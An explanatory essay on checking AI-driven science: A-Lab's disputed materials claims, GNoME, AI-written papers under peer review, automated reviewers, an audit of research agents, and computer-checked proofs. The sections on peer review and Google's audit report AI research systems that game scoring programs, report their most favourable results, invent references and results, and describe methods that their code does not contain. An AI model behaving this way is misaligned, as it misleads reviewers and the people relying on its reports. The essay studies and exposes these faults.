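One of A-Lab's targets, Mg₃NiO₄, shows how a material can match a predicted compound's composition but not its structure. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide have the same crystal structure, so nickel atoms can easily replace magnesium atoms. In the predicted compound, nickel occupies every fourth metal position in a regular arrangement, while in the disordered version the two metals are distributed at random in the same proportions. Chemists had studied such disordered mixtures for decades.

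The ordered arrangement repeats every 4.2 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). With X-rays of wavelength 1.54 ångströms, layers this far apart would produce a peak at about 21.1°. Other layers lie halfway between them, and the two sets of reflections are exactly out of step. In the disordered crystal, every layer has the same average mixture of metals, so the reflections cancel and there is no peak. Only alternate layers contain nickel in the ordered crystal, so the reflections cancel only partly and a peak remains. A-Lab's sample had no such peak.

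The spacing also reveals the sample's composition, because it changes almost in proportion to the amount of nickel. It is 4.214 ångströms in magnesium oxide, 4.172 in nickel oxide and 4.203 in A-Lab's sample. The nickel share is therefore

(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26,

close to the 25% in Mg₃NiO₄. The robots had combined the metals in the right proportions but had apparently made the disordered version.

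The database could not have predicted this, because a standard DFT calculation needs a definite atom at every position. The Materials Project therefore lists only ordered structures, and it ranks their stability at absolute zero. In a furnace, heat favours disorder. At temperature T, random mixing in these proportions can lower the free energy by up to

−kT(0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75) ≈ 0.56kT

per metal atom, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 °C, this is about 31 thousandths of an electronvolt for each atom in the crystal, including the oxygen. The calculated gain from forming the ordered compound out of the two oxides is only 11.

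### The re-analysis

Soon after the paper appeared, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised it on X. He then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University on a full re-analysis, which they and their co-workers released as a preprint in January 2024. In the published version, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined 43 products. These were the original 41 and two that the Berkeley researchers had made by reheating failed samples themselves. In seven of the 43, even the Berkeley group's own figures put the target at less than half of the sample. Leeman and colleagues looked for four kinds of error in the other 36:

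| Error | Products affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The fit is too poor to identify the compound | 18 | KBaPrWO₆ |
| The researchers fitted a different structure from the predicted one | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄ |
| The data do not show the predicted order, and a disordered version is known | 24 | MgTi₂NiO₆ |
| The compound was already in the main database of known crystals | 3 | MnAgO₂ |

Some products had more than one error, and only one of the 36 had none.

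The evidence is stronger in some cases than in others. An ordered form of Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂ would have a strong peak at 17.9°, which is missing, so A-Lab did not make that form. For MgTi₂NiO₆, order would change only the heights of the peaks, and only slightly, so the data cannot show whether the product is ordered. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the peak that would distinguish the two forms lies at 9.3°, but A-Lab's scans began at 10°. For the last two, Leeman and colleagues prefer the known compound because the data can be explained without a new one.

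Five targets contained lead and antimony in a structure related to Naples yellow, an artists' pigment. The claim for one of them depended on the arrangement of tin and antimony atoms, which scatter X-rays almost identically because they have 50 and 51 electrons. Leeman and colleagues could explain its X-ray pattern with a disordered compound known since the 1980s and some leftover tin oxide. The ancient Egyptians had used variants of the pigment that contained tin.

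Leeman and colleagues accepted that A-Lab might have made three compounds as predicted, which would be a success rate of 5%, but other scientists had already reported all three. They concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Their own fits are limited because they had to recover the measurements from published graphs and did not know the X-ray machine's settings, and they do not claim the fits are definitive. They also say other recipes might still produce the ordered compounds.

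### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, had already replied to Palgrave in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he provided more data that he said confirmed A-Lab had made the compounds. He also wrote that he had "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement", but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. That argument is a reasonable defence of the project as a demonstration, but it does not support the individual identifications, which depend on the quality of the refinement.

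In an *Author Correction* in *Nature*, Szymanski and colleagues later withdrew part of the claim. They said that "new" had meant new to A-Lab's prediction software, not necessarily new to science. They removed one target that the training data had included by mistake. They also reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand, which confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes and left four inconclusive. Outside reviewers checked the new analysis.

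| Account | Compounds made | What counts as success | New to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 41 of 58 (71%) | A-Lab found the target, in some cases as a minor part of the sample | All 41 |
| Leeman and colleagues | 3 of 58 (5%) | The predicted compound is a convincing or at least plausible explanation of the data | None |
| Corrected paper | 36 of 57 (63%) | The data fit well only if the sample contains the target, ordered or disordered | No claim |

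The 36 compounds in the corrected paper are not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues checked for errors. A summary line above one online copy of the corrected paper still reports 41 "novel compounds" from 58 targets.

Much of the gap between 5% and 63% comes from different definitions of success. The Berkeley group counts a disordered version of a target as a success if it has the same composition and basic crystal structure. Leeman and colleagues do not, because order affects properties such as magnetism and electrical conduction, and because the disordered version was usually already known. The Berkeley definition is reasonable for a claim that robots can make a powder of a given composition, but too generous for a claim that they made the predicted crystal.

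Some of the disagreement is about what the samples contain. One intended product was K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃, but Leeman and colleagues interpret the sample as a mixture of chromium oxide and a known phosphate without chromium. Refitting the same diffraction pattern may not resolve this, but measuring the elements in individual grains would show whether the phosphate contains chromium. The Berkeley supplement describes such a measurement for a failed sample. The ratio of phosphorus to metal was 0.37 instead of the expected 0.66, which suggested that much of the phosphate had evaporated in the furnace.

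The corrected supplement also weakens the original claim of novelty. Excluding the targets listed as failures, it covers 42 compounds and cites other scientists' reports of the same or a closely related composition for 38 of them. One of those reports, on a natural mineral with the same composition as the target CaFe₂P₂O₉, appeared after the Berkeley group submitted its paper. That target is also the only one whose identification Leeman and colleagues found convincing.

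### DeepMind's predicted crystals

At the same time, Google DeepMind published a much larger claim, that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new stable crystals. GNoME generates candidates by replacing atoms in known crystals and by random search. A neural network estimates which candidates are stable, DFT calculations check the promising ones, and the results help train the network for the next round. DFT calculations therefore both guide the search and determine which crystals count as stable.

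A-Lab's failures show why calculated stability needs a laboratory test. Its attempts to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ kept producing LaMnO₃, a well-known compound that DFT had wrongly rated as highly unstable. With a corrected energy for LaMnO₃, the calculation would probably rate La₅Mn₅O₁₆ as unstable. Across all 57 targets, A-Lab's success had no clear relation to calculated stability, although the researchers had chosen only targets calculated to be stable or nearly so.

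Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led DeepMind's materials team, argued that GNoME could go beyond its training data. According to Axios' *An AI boost for developing new materials* (2023), he gave the example that the system was trained on crystals of up to four elements but could predict crystals of five or six. However, a crystal with a new combination of elements can still closely resemble a known one, especially if a program generated it by swapping similar atoms.

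The chemists Cheetham and Seshadri raised this objection, among others, in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* (April 2024). They examined a sample of the predictions and found many minor variants of known materials. They concluded that there was little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Leeman and colleagues had looked at only a small fraction of DeepMind's list, but they noticed the same problem with disorder there as in A-Lab's targets.

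DeepMind's researchers have a partial answer. According to Leeman and colleagues, the researchers explained that GNoME had used a 2021 copy of the crystal database, and they count other scientists' later discoveries of some predicted materials as a success. Leeman and colleagues agree. These discoveries work like a hidden test, but the test is less reliable if the database was missing materials that were already known. One of A-Lab's targets, MnAgO₂, entered the database in 2021, although chemists had reported making it in 2007. Some of GNoME's 2.2 million predictions are also likely to match later discoveries by chance. A match shows that a crystal can exist, but it does not answer the objections about minor variants and usefulness.

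### Four separate questions

Both disputes combined questions that need different evidence:

| Question | A-Lab's evidence in 2023 | DeepMind's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone make a material? | Robots made real powders | Other laboratories have made some of the crystals |
| Does it have the claimed structure? | A-Lab's software fitted the X-ray data, and people stepped in when the fit was poor | Calculation, except for crystals that others have made |
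| Is it new? | The researchers searched databases | The researchers searched a database |
| Is it useful? | No test | No laboratory test |

A-Lab's weak step was identification. If the software reported a good fit, the original procedure did not require anyone outside the system to confirm it. Human intervention did not always help. When the ordered structure fitted badly, the researchers sometimes tried a disordered one and still counted the target as made. The disordered structure may have described the powder correctly, but it lacked the ordering that would have made the material new.

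The novelty check had a different fault. The researchers checked whether each target was new before A-Lab tried to make it, so if the furnace produced something else, they had checked the wrong compound. A sound procedure would identify the product first and then search for earlier reports of it, including reports of disordered versions. Most of DeepMind's crystals have not been made, so their structure and stability both rest on calculation.

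A powder can pass a test of usefulness, such as working well as a battery material, even if its makers have misidentified it. But other laboratories will find it hard to reproduce or improve the powder if they do not know what it is.

### A second instrument

Newer autonomous laboratories often use more than one kind of measurement. The review *Artificial intelligence-driven autonomous laboratory for accelerating chemical discovery* describes a chemistry laboratory from 2024 in which mobile robots carry products to a mass spectrometer, which measures the mass of the molecules, and to a nuclear magnetic resonance instrument, which gives information about how their atoms are connected. Two molecules with the same mass usually give different magnetic resonance results, so using both instruments can reveal errors that either one alone would miss.

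This works well for molecules because each has a fixed composition. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that changing a molecule's composition usually changes its crystal structure in an obvious way, whereas an inorganic solid can keep the same structure while some of its atoms change. She said A-Lab's approach was interesting and worth publishing, but that a knowledgeable person still had to analyse the data.

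Adding instruments does not automatically provide evidence that certifies a result. In 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced CRESt, a system for discovering catalysts. It photographs its samples with an automated electron microscope and uses the images to help choose the next experiment. CRESt also measures how well each catalyst performs, which tests usefulness directly. To certify the best catalyst, researchers would still need to make it again and measure it outside the search.

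For inorganic powders, Szymanski and colleagues suggest adding electron microscopy and mass spectrometry to X-ray diffraction. Leeman and colleagues recommend measuring every new material's composition and testing known compounds as alternative explanations. They warn that if people have to do the final analysis, a robotic laboratory may be no faster than an ordinary one. People would have less to do if they checked only the claimed successes. A-Lab ran about 21 experiments a day but originally reported two or three new compounds a day, few enough for chemists to examine each one before publication.

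## Peer review of papers written by AI

In peer review, a journal or conference sends a paper to several specialists, who judge its methods, importance and clarity and recommend whether to accept it. Some developers of automated research systems have submitted their systems' papers for peer review because human researchers have to pass the same test.

### The AI Scientist's workshop paper

Sakana AI, the company behind the faulty kernels, also worked with university researchers on the AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas in machine learning, runs the experiments and writes the papers. Lu, Lu and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and reported the results in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (*Nature*, 2026). Workshops are small meetings attached to a conference, and they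 usually accept papers more readily than the conference itself. This one was about the limitations of deep learning and welcomed negative results.

The researchers gave the system the workshop's theme and let it generate ideas, experiments and papers. At each stage, people kept only the most promising outputs. They chose the final three papers by checking that the idea suited the workshop, that the code correctly implemented it and ran without errors, and that the formatting was right. Nobody edited the papers. The article's main text does not state how many papers the system generated in total.

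The workshop's reviewers assessed 43 papers, including these three. They knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. One of the AI papers, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, where 6 means "weak accept" and 7 means "accept". It ranked in the top 45% of submissions, and the organisers said they would most likely have accepted it. The other two did not meet the bar for acceptance. Lu and colleagues withdrew the successful paper, as planned, because scientists had not yet agreed on standards for disclosing and evaluating AI-generated work. Sakana AI has also called for clear norms.

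The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, which limits how much an acceptance can show. By Bayes' rule,

P(sound | accepted) = P(accepted | sound) × P(sound) / P(accepted).

With a 70% acceptance rate, acceptance can multiply the probability that a typical submission is sound by at most 1 / 0.70, or 1.43, because P(accepted | sound) cannot exceed 1. If half of the submissions were sound, at most 71% of the accepted ones would be. The main ICLR conference accepted 32% of its submissions that year, so acceptance there could multiply the probability by up to 3.1.

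Lu and colleagues argue that the human filtering only reduced costs, because the system would have produced the same three papers without it. This defends the claim that the system can write a paper good enough for a workshop, but it does not show how often the system does so. Even among papers that people had already selected, one acceptance in three is compatible with a true success rate from 1% to 91%. The acceptance also partly reflects the work of the people who chose the papers, because they had checked the code, which reviewers rarely do.

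The team's own researchers later reviewed all three papers and concluded that one met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's. Lu and colleagues say the system often produces underdeveloped ideas, faulty implementations, duplicated figures and inaccurate citations. A review in *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), an earlier report on the system, gave one manuscript 3 out of 10 by workshop standards and 2 by conference standards. The reviewer found wrongly described and duplicated figures, a missing citation and too little evidence for the conclusions.

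### How often two committees disagree

The workshop's verdict might also have been different with other reviewers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, summarise two experiments at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round of review.

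These two figures imply an acceptance rate of about 25%. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would disagree on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of them. The real committees disagreed only about a third less often than that. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a preprint version of the *Nature* article, describes the 2021 experiment as the only modern one of its kind, so the best figures predate the recent growth in AI-written papers and reviews.

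Experts can reasonably differ about whether a correct result is important, so disagreement between reviewers does not always mean that one of them has made a mistake. Reviewers can also agree about a result that is wrong. NeurIPS asks its reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line, and they seldom re-run the experiments. Two committees could therefore accept the same paper without either noticing that its code does not do what the text describes. Kirgis and colleagues add that submissions have grown so much that conferences often assign papers to inexperienced reviewers or to people from other fields.

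### An automated reviewer as a steering signal

Sakana's researchers and their colleagues also built an automated reviewer. A language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, writes five reviews of a paper by following the NeurIPS guidelines. It then takes the role of the senior reviewer and makes a decision based on all five. Lu and colleagues tested it on papers that people had submitted to ICLR and compared its decisions with the conference's. They describe its performance as comparable to that of human reviewers, using the 2021 NeurIPS experiment as the human standard:

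| Measure | Second human committee (NeurIPS 2021) | Automated reviewer (ICLR 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted papers that it also accepted | 48% | 83% |
| Share of rejected papers that it also rejected | 83% | 48% |
| Average of the two (balanced accuracy) | 66% | 66% |

Human committees and the automated reviewer have the same average error rate but tend to make opposite errors. Human committees rejected many papers that another committee had accepted, while the automated reviewer accepted about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected. If a conference accepts 32 of 100 submissions, the automated reviewer would, at these error rates, accept about 27 of those and 35 of the other 68, so most of the papers it accepted would be ones the conference had rejected. Yamada and colleagues note that the comparison is not exact, because the human committees and the automated reviewer assessed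 different papers at different conferences.

A lenient reviewer can still be useful for steering research if it ranks good papers above bad ones. It is cheap and can review every draft. Lu and colleagues used its scores to compare versions of the AI Scientist, and found that scores rose with newer language models and with more experiments per paper. Other language models guide the search within each project. For example, GPT-4o selects which experiment to develop further based on its results, how training progressed and the quality of the graphs.

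These rising scores are weaker evidence that the science improved. The researchers had checked the automated reviewer against decisions on human-written papers, and AI-written papers may have different faults. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes MLRC-Bench, a benchmark in which ratings of a method's novelty had almost no correlation (−0.06) with how well the method worked. Those ratings may have been accurate, since a method can work well without being novel, but a system that optimised them would not necessarily find better methods.

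The workshop's reviewers saw each finished paper once, and their comments had no influence on it. If a system revises and resubmits a paper after every review, acceptance gradually becomes weaker evidence of the paper's quality, partly because each submission is another chance to get lucky. In the NeurIPS experiment, a paper that one committee had rejected had a 17% chance of being accepted by the other. If every new committee had an independent 17% chance of accepting an unchanged paper, five submissions would give it a 61% chance of being accepted at least once.

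Revision adds to the effect of luck, because a written review reveals far more than the one-bit Ladder does. If a reviewer objects to a weak comparison, the system can run a better one, or delete the comparison and soften the sentence that relied on it. Either change may satisfy the reviewer, but only the better comparison adds evidence. After many rounds, a high score may show only that the system has learned what this reviewer notices. A fresh copy of the reviewing model would probably have the same blind spots. Human authors also revise papers for reviewers, often with good results, but they usually get only a few rounds.

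### Agents on unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues used final reviewers who graded only the finished papers. In their "shadow evaluation", they took the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public and gave each question to an agent. The original authors worded the questions, without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set the budgets. One of the original authors then reviewed the agent's work as a conference submission. The agent could not look up the answer, and the reviewer had spent months on the same problem.

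One question was about the personas that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for language-model use, additional money for GPUs and full web access. It also had to get its drafts reviewed by another AI agent and by outside reviewing tools.

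Both original authors rejected the results. The paper on personas scored 2 out of 6 and the paper on tables scored 1, the lowest possible. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personas, called the choice of experiments "bizarre" and said that the five main character traits appeared hand-picked and that one measure might be circular. For the paper on tables, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap". Both reviewers also found the writing hard to follow.

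According to the logs, the agent reached its weak conclusion about tables after considering six approaches and abandoning them all within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on data it had artificially altered. It had 110 hours left but never resumed the search for a working method. Both agents left more than half of their language-model budget unspent. The agents' engineering was much better. They repaired broken GPU servers and ran hundreds of experiments without human help. The reviewers also praised their literature reviews and found a few minor results interesting.

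The AI agent that reviewed the drafts never recommended acceptance, even after repeated revision. It identified many of the faults that human experts later raised, but listed them among many minor ones. The agents that wrote the papers responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to one lenient outside tool that had recommended accepting early drafts, and mentioned its verdict in their final reports. Choosing the most favourable of several reviewers is another way to select a score that is high by chance.

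Because both papers were bad, the experiment cannot show whether the AI reviewer can tell good papers from bad ones. A program that rejected everything would have produced the same results. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this. Giving the reviewer some good papers as well, like the positive controls in an assay, would fix the problem.

Two cases also provide little evidence about how often agents would succeed. An agent with a 50% chance of acceptance would fail twice in a row a quarter of the time, and two failures are statistically compatible with a success rate as high as 78%. The detailed reasons for rejection are more informative than the count, especially because similar faults appeared when the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol and different software to repeat the project on tables. That agent did find real data that had changed over time or place, but it used its whole budget in just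 over two days and again produced no new method.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. Any of these facts could have made them harsher or affected what they noticed. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Some of the researchers who led the study say they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The research team released the reviews and, for the project that is now public, the agent's paper and logs, so other specialists can judge the work. The team plans to repeat the test with more papers and newer models.

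### Papers that passed automated review

In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) had people judge AI-written papers that automated reviewers had accepted. They started with eight papers that had won awards at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning and reduced each to a description of its hypotheses, experimental design, measures and main findings. They then asked six research systems, including two versions of the AI Scientist, to write a paper from each description. Three of the 48 attempts failed and eight papers were too short, which left 37. Three automated reviewers assessed these for a conference on AI scientists, and the conference's automated process accepted 10.

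Three people with research experience in machine learning then reviewed each of the ten papers. Their average ratings were mostly between "reject" and "borderline reject", and all three reviewers gave a "strong reject" to the only accepted paper by AI-Researcher, one of the systems. Gaddipati and colleagues report that reviewers identified fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of the human evaluations. Their abstract gives this figure as a share of the automated acceptances, but 59% of ten papers is not a whole number, so it must refer to individual evaluations.

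Some of the ten papers probably passed by luck, which may explain part of the difference between the automated and human ratings. The human reviewers also knew that every paper came from an AI system, which may have affected their ratings. Neither explanation accounts for the fabricated results, which a reliable reviewer should have caught.

The overall ratings from automated and human reviewers correlated at only 0.29. With ten papers, the true correlation could lie anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8, so we can't tell from these data whether the automated reviewers can predict human opinion. The two groups agreed better on soundness (0.77) and on the importance of the contribution (0.84). People did not review the 27 papers that the automated process had rejected, so the number of good papers it missed is also unknown.

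One of the six systems, CycleResearcher, only generates text and runs no experiments. Its papers still did slightly better with the human reviewers than those of the other systems, and only a third of the evaluations flagged fabricated or unsupported claims in them. Some of its papers may not have needed experiments, since two of the eight originals argued for a position instead of reporting results. But if a paper reports experimental results, a reviewer who sees only the text may be unable to tell that nobody ran the experiments.

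### Google's audit of claims against evidence

Google researchers tried to catch such faults by comparing papers with the code and records behind them. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited 75 papers by five research systems, including one they had built. Each system wrote three papers on each of five problems in computer engineering, such as reducing the cost of moving data between cloud services. All five systems used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In July, Meng and Pfister (2026) presented this work to a wider audience under a new name in *Science One Framework*.

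The audit consists of four checks:

- **Score.** The researchers run the submitted program again and compare its score with the one in the paper, allowing for normal variation.
- **Rules.** Language models inspect the program for violations of the task, such as exploiting the scoring method, and a majority of five judges has to agree.
- **References.** Software looks up every reference in scholarly databases.
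- **Method.** Language models compare the paper's description of its method with the code.

| System | Scores confirmed | Programs that broke the rules | Invented references | Methods that matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
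| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne (Google) | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The score check covers only 12 papers per system because scores on one task depend on the computer used. For the four systems that Google did not build, 18 of 48 scores failed the check, about 8% of the references did not exist, and 35 of 60 papers described a method that did not match the code. Some of AutoResearchClaw's scores failed because the submitted program lacked files it needed or the system had used a different version of the scoring program, so these figures do not only reflect dishonest or careless writing. Meng and colleagues say that the AI Scientist's results on rules and methods are not comparable with the other systems' results, because they had to adapt it heavily to tasks it was not designed for.

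People confirmed every fault that the first three checks reported, but Meng and colleagues did not measure how many faults the audit missed. In one task from their paper, which involved arranging tables of data, three systems independently found a way to rearrange columns that raised the score and that the scoring program did not detect. The four or five judges should have reached the same verdict on each system's use of the trick, but a majority flagged it only for AI-Researcher. Two of the five judges flagged DeepScientist's version and one flagged ScientistOne's. The audit therefore missed two of the three known cases, and ScientistOne's record of no broken rules is too favourable.

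ScientistOne had a further advantage in the audit, because checks much like the audit's had already guided its writing. Before it finishes a paper, its software compares each claim with the recorded evidence and rewrites or removes unsupported ones, which is a sensible way to write a paper. The score and reference checks remain convincing, since whether a program reproduces its score or a reference exists is a matter of fact. The comparison of method and code depends on the opinion of language models, so it would be better for another team to repeat it with different judges.

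The audit also leaves out much of what reviewers assess, such as whether a real reference supports the sentence that cites it and whether an accurate paper is trivial. When Google's researchers gave the 75 papers to an automated reviewer, it accepted only 6 of ScientistOne's 15. Three ScientistOne papers on the same task received scores of 1, 3 and 8 out of 10. A frequent criticism in the reviews, across all the systems, was that papers lacked comparisons with published methods.

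### What code, logs and failed runs add

Several of Google's cases show why reviewers need more than the text of a paper. One AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a task scored from 0 to 1. The system had invented its own measure and used it throughout, so the paper was internally consistent. A reviewer could have found the error by looking up the official scale or running the official scoring program.

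Reviewers with access to the code can find errors that a correct score would hide. Another AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score within 3% of the re-run result but attributed it to an elaborate algorithm that was not in the program. Agents that re-run a paper's code can detect a wrong score, but they will miss this kind of error unless they also compare the text with the code.

Reviewers can use logs to find out why a number is wrong. An AI Scientist paper reported a score of 25.39, but the submitted program scored 22.79. The logs showed that the higher score came from a variant tested in a later experiment. The language model that wrote the paper had received the results of every stage and reported the most favourable one. Without the logs, a reviewer would have seen only the mismatch, which a missing file could also have caused.

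Records of failed runs show how many attempts a result was selected from. A p-value of 0.01 is much weaker evidence if the log shows 40 independent analyses instead of one, because chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low 33% of the time. Kirgis and colleagues warn that a developer can likewise submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances, so readers need to know how many papers the system wrote and how many the developer submitted.

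Failed runs also help reviewers judge negative results. The claim that no signal could detect changes in tabular data looks much weaker when a reader knows that the agent gave up on all its ideas within 14 hours. The logs can also count in a system's favour. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result, but the main agent caught all five before they reached the final paper.

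Reviewers can rely on such records only if the system cannot rewrite them. In Google's system, the scoring program's raw output goes into a record that the language model writing the paper cannot change. An agent's own log of its work is weaker evidence, because the agent may leave out an experiment or describe it wrongly. Even with a complete record, few conference reviewers would have time to study six days of an agent's activity. Software can search the record for mismatched numbers and unreported attempts, which leaves reviewers more time to judge whether the experiments answer the question.

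## Computer-checked proofs and expert review in mathematics

Reviewers of an experimental paper have to judge how well its evidence supports its claims, but a computer can check whether each step of a mathematical proof follows from the earlier ones. Mathematicians do this checking with proof assistants, programs in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. Lean is the best-known proof assistant in recent AI work.

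### How Lean checks a proof

Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. The work has three parts:

1. **Statement.** The author defines an even number as one that equals 2k for some whole number k. The theorem then says that if a and b are even, so is a + b.
2. **Proof.** The author writes a as 2j and b as 2k, and offers j + k as the whole number that shows a + b to be even.
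3. **Check.** Lean translates the proof into elementary steps and passes them to its kernel, a small program that applies the basic rules of logic. The kernel confirms that j + k is a whole number and that 2j + 2k = 2(j + k) follows from a theorem it has already checked.

If the author had written j + k + 1, the kernel would have rejected the proof. A language model can therefore write the proof, however many mistakes it makes, because no step counts until the kernel accepts it.

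Authors can also leave a gap with the command "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step provisionally. Or they can add an axiom, which is a statement Lean accepts without proof. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, including the one that "sorry" introduces. Reservoir's *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean*, for example, describes four theorems about fluids that depend only on Lean's three standard axioms and contain no gaps. The axiom list is the first thing to check when receiving a Lean proof.

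Formal proofs used to be rare because they took so much work. Cook (2026) writes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that producing them was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently, and that several recent AI proofs have come with a Lean version.

### Unlimited attempts

A checker is sound if it accepts only valid proofs. Suppose that a language model judges proofs instead of Lean, and that it wrongly accepts 0.1% of false ones. If a research system submits 1,000 false proofs and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is

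1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%.

If a judge accepts 0.1% of false proofs, the chance that it accepts at least one in 10,000 false attempts is over 99.99%. If one proof among 1,000 is correct, the judge will probably accept it, but it will also accept one false proof on average, so about half of the accepted proofs will be false. To keep the chance of any false acceptance in 1,000 attempts to 5%, the judge would need an error rate of about 0.005%, the rate that Nakkiran and Błasiok's method requires for 1,000 hypotheses.

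A real judge's errors are unlikely to be independent, and a search that learns from the verdicts will produce more of the arguments that the judge wrongly accepts. A sound checker never accepts a false proof, so a proof that passes is equally reliable no matter how many attempts the system made or how it chose them.

The kernel is still software, and a bug could make it accept a false proof. A search that makes millions of attempts might find such a bug, so important proofs are worth checking again with an independently written kernel.

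### Mathematical objects scored by exact code

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, introduced in 2023, uses exact checks to search for mathematical objects. A language model writes short programs, separate code runs and scores them, and the best ones go back to the model as examples to improve on. FunSearch worked on the cap set problem, which is to find the most points a grid can hold if no three lie on a line. In eight dimensions, each point is a list of eight digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different points form a line if their digits in every position add up to a multiple of 3. FunSearch found a valid set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496.

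Any two points determine the third point on their line. A program can therefore check all 130,816 pairs in the 512-point set, using only whole numbers, and confirm that the third point is never in the set. FunSearch used the size of the set to guide its search, and the same number is the record. The set would be valid even if the winning program had been a lucky guess among thousands.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method requires. A program can confirm that the new method works by comparing 4,096 coefficients with the correct values.

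One score can both steer a search and certify its result if it tests the whole claim and cannot be wrong about it. Counting 512 points, for example, does not show that no larger set exists. FunSearch also looked for rules for packing items into bins, and scored them on sample collections of items. Those scores are exact for the samples, but showing that a rule works well on other items requires testing it on new ones, just as a machine-learning model needs new test data.

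Rounding can also break an evaluator. Suppose that a program looks for whole numbers that satisfy x¹² + y¹² = z¹², and ignores differences smaller than one part in ten billion. It will accept

3,987¹² + 4,365¹² = 4,472¹²,

because the two sides differ by only about two parts in 100 billion. The equation is false, since both numbers on the left are divisible by 3 and 4,472 is not.

An evaluator that tests only some cases has a similar weakness. The function sin²(1,000πx) is zero at every multiple of 0.001 but rises to 1 between them, so a program that checks only those points would report that the function is always zero. Such faults produce high scores, so a search is likely to find them, as Sakana's search for fast kernels did. Researchers can prevent this with exact arithmetic, or with a calculation that proves a limit on the error over the whole range.

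### What OpenAI claims to have proved

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that a system of AI agents had solved one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an external force such as stirring. The second equation means that the fluid keeps a constant density. Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time.

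The institute's official description, by the mathematician Charles Fefferman, offers four statements, and a proof of any one would settle the prize problem:

| Statement | Space | External force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite | None | Every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth forever |
| B | Repeating | None | The same as A |
| C | Infinite | Smooth | For some start and force, no flow stays smooth forever with bounded energy |
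| D | Repeating | Smooth | For some start and force, no flow stays smooth forever |

OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. In its construction, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that spirals inwards, stretches and speeds up without limit.

The energy can stay finite because the fast region shrinks. The kinetic energy of a small ball of fluid is proportional to the square of its speed times the cube of its radius. If the radius falls to a tenth and the speed rises tenfold, the energy is multiplied by 100 and divided by 1,000, so it falls to a tenth.

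The problem is hard because the force must be smooth. It is easy to choose a velocity that becomes infinite and use the equation to calculate the required force, but that force will usually become infinite too. In OpenAI's solution, the large terms for acceleration, pressure, viscosity and the transfer of momentum cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth.

Statements A and C could both be true, because an unforced fluid might always stay smooth even though a carefully chosen force can make another one break down. OpenAI's result, if correct, answers the question as the institute wrote it, but leaves open whether a fluid can develop a singularity without an external force. According to Scientific American, which calls the force an "often-overlooked piece" of the problem, the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already recognised it as a possible way to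 break the equations.

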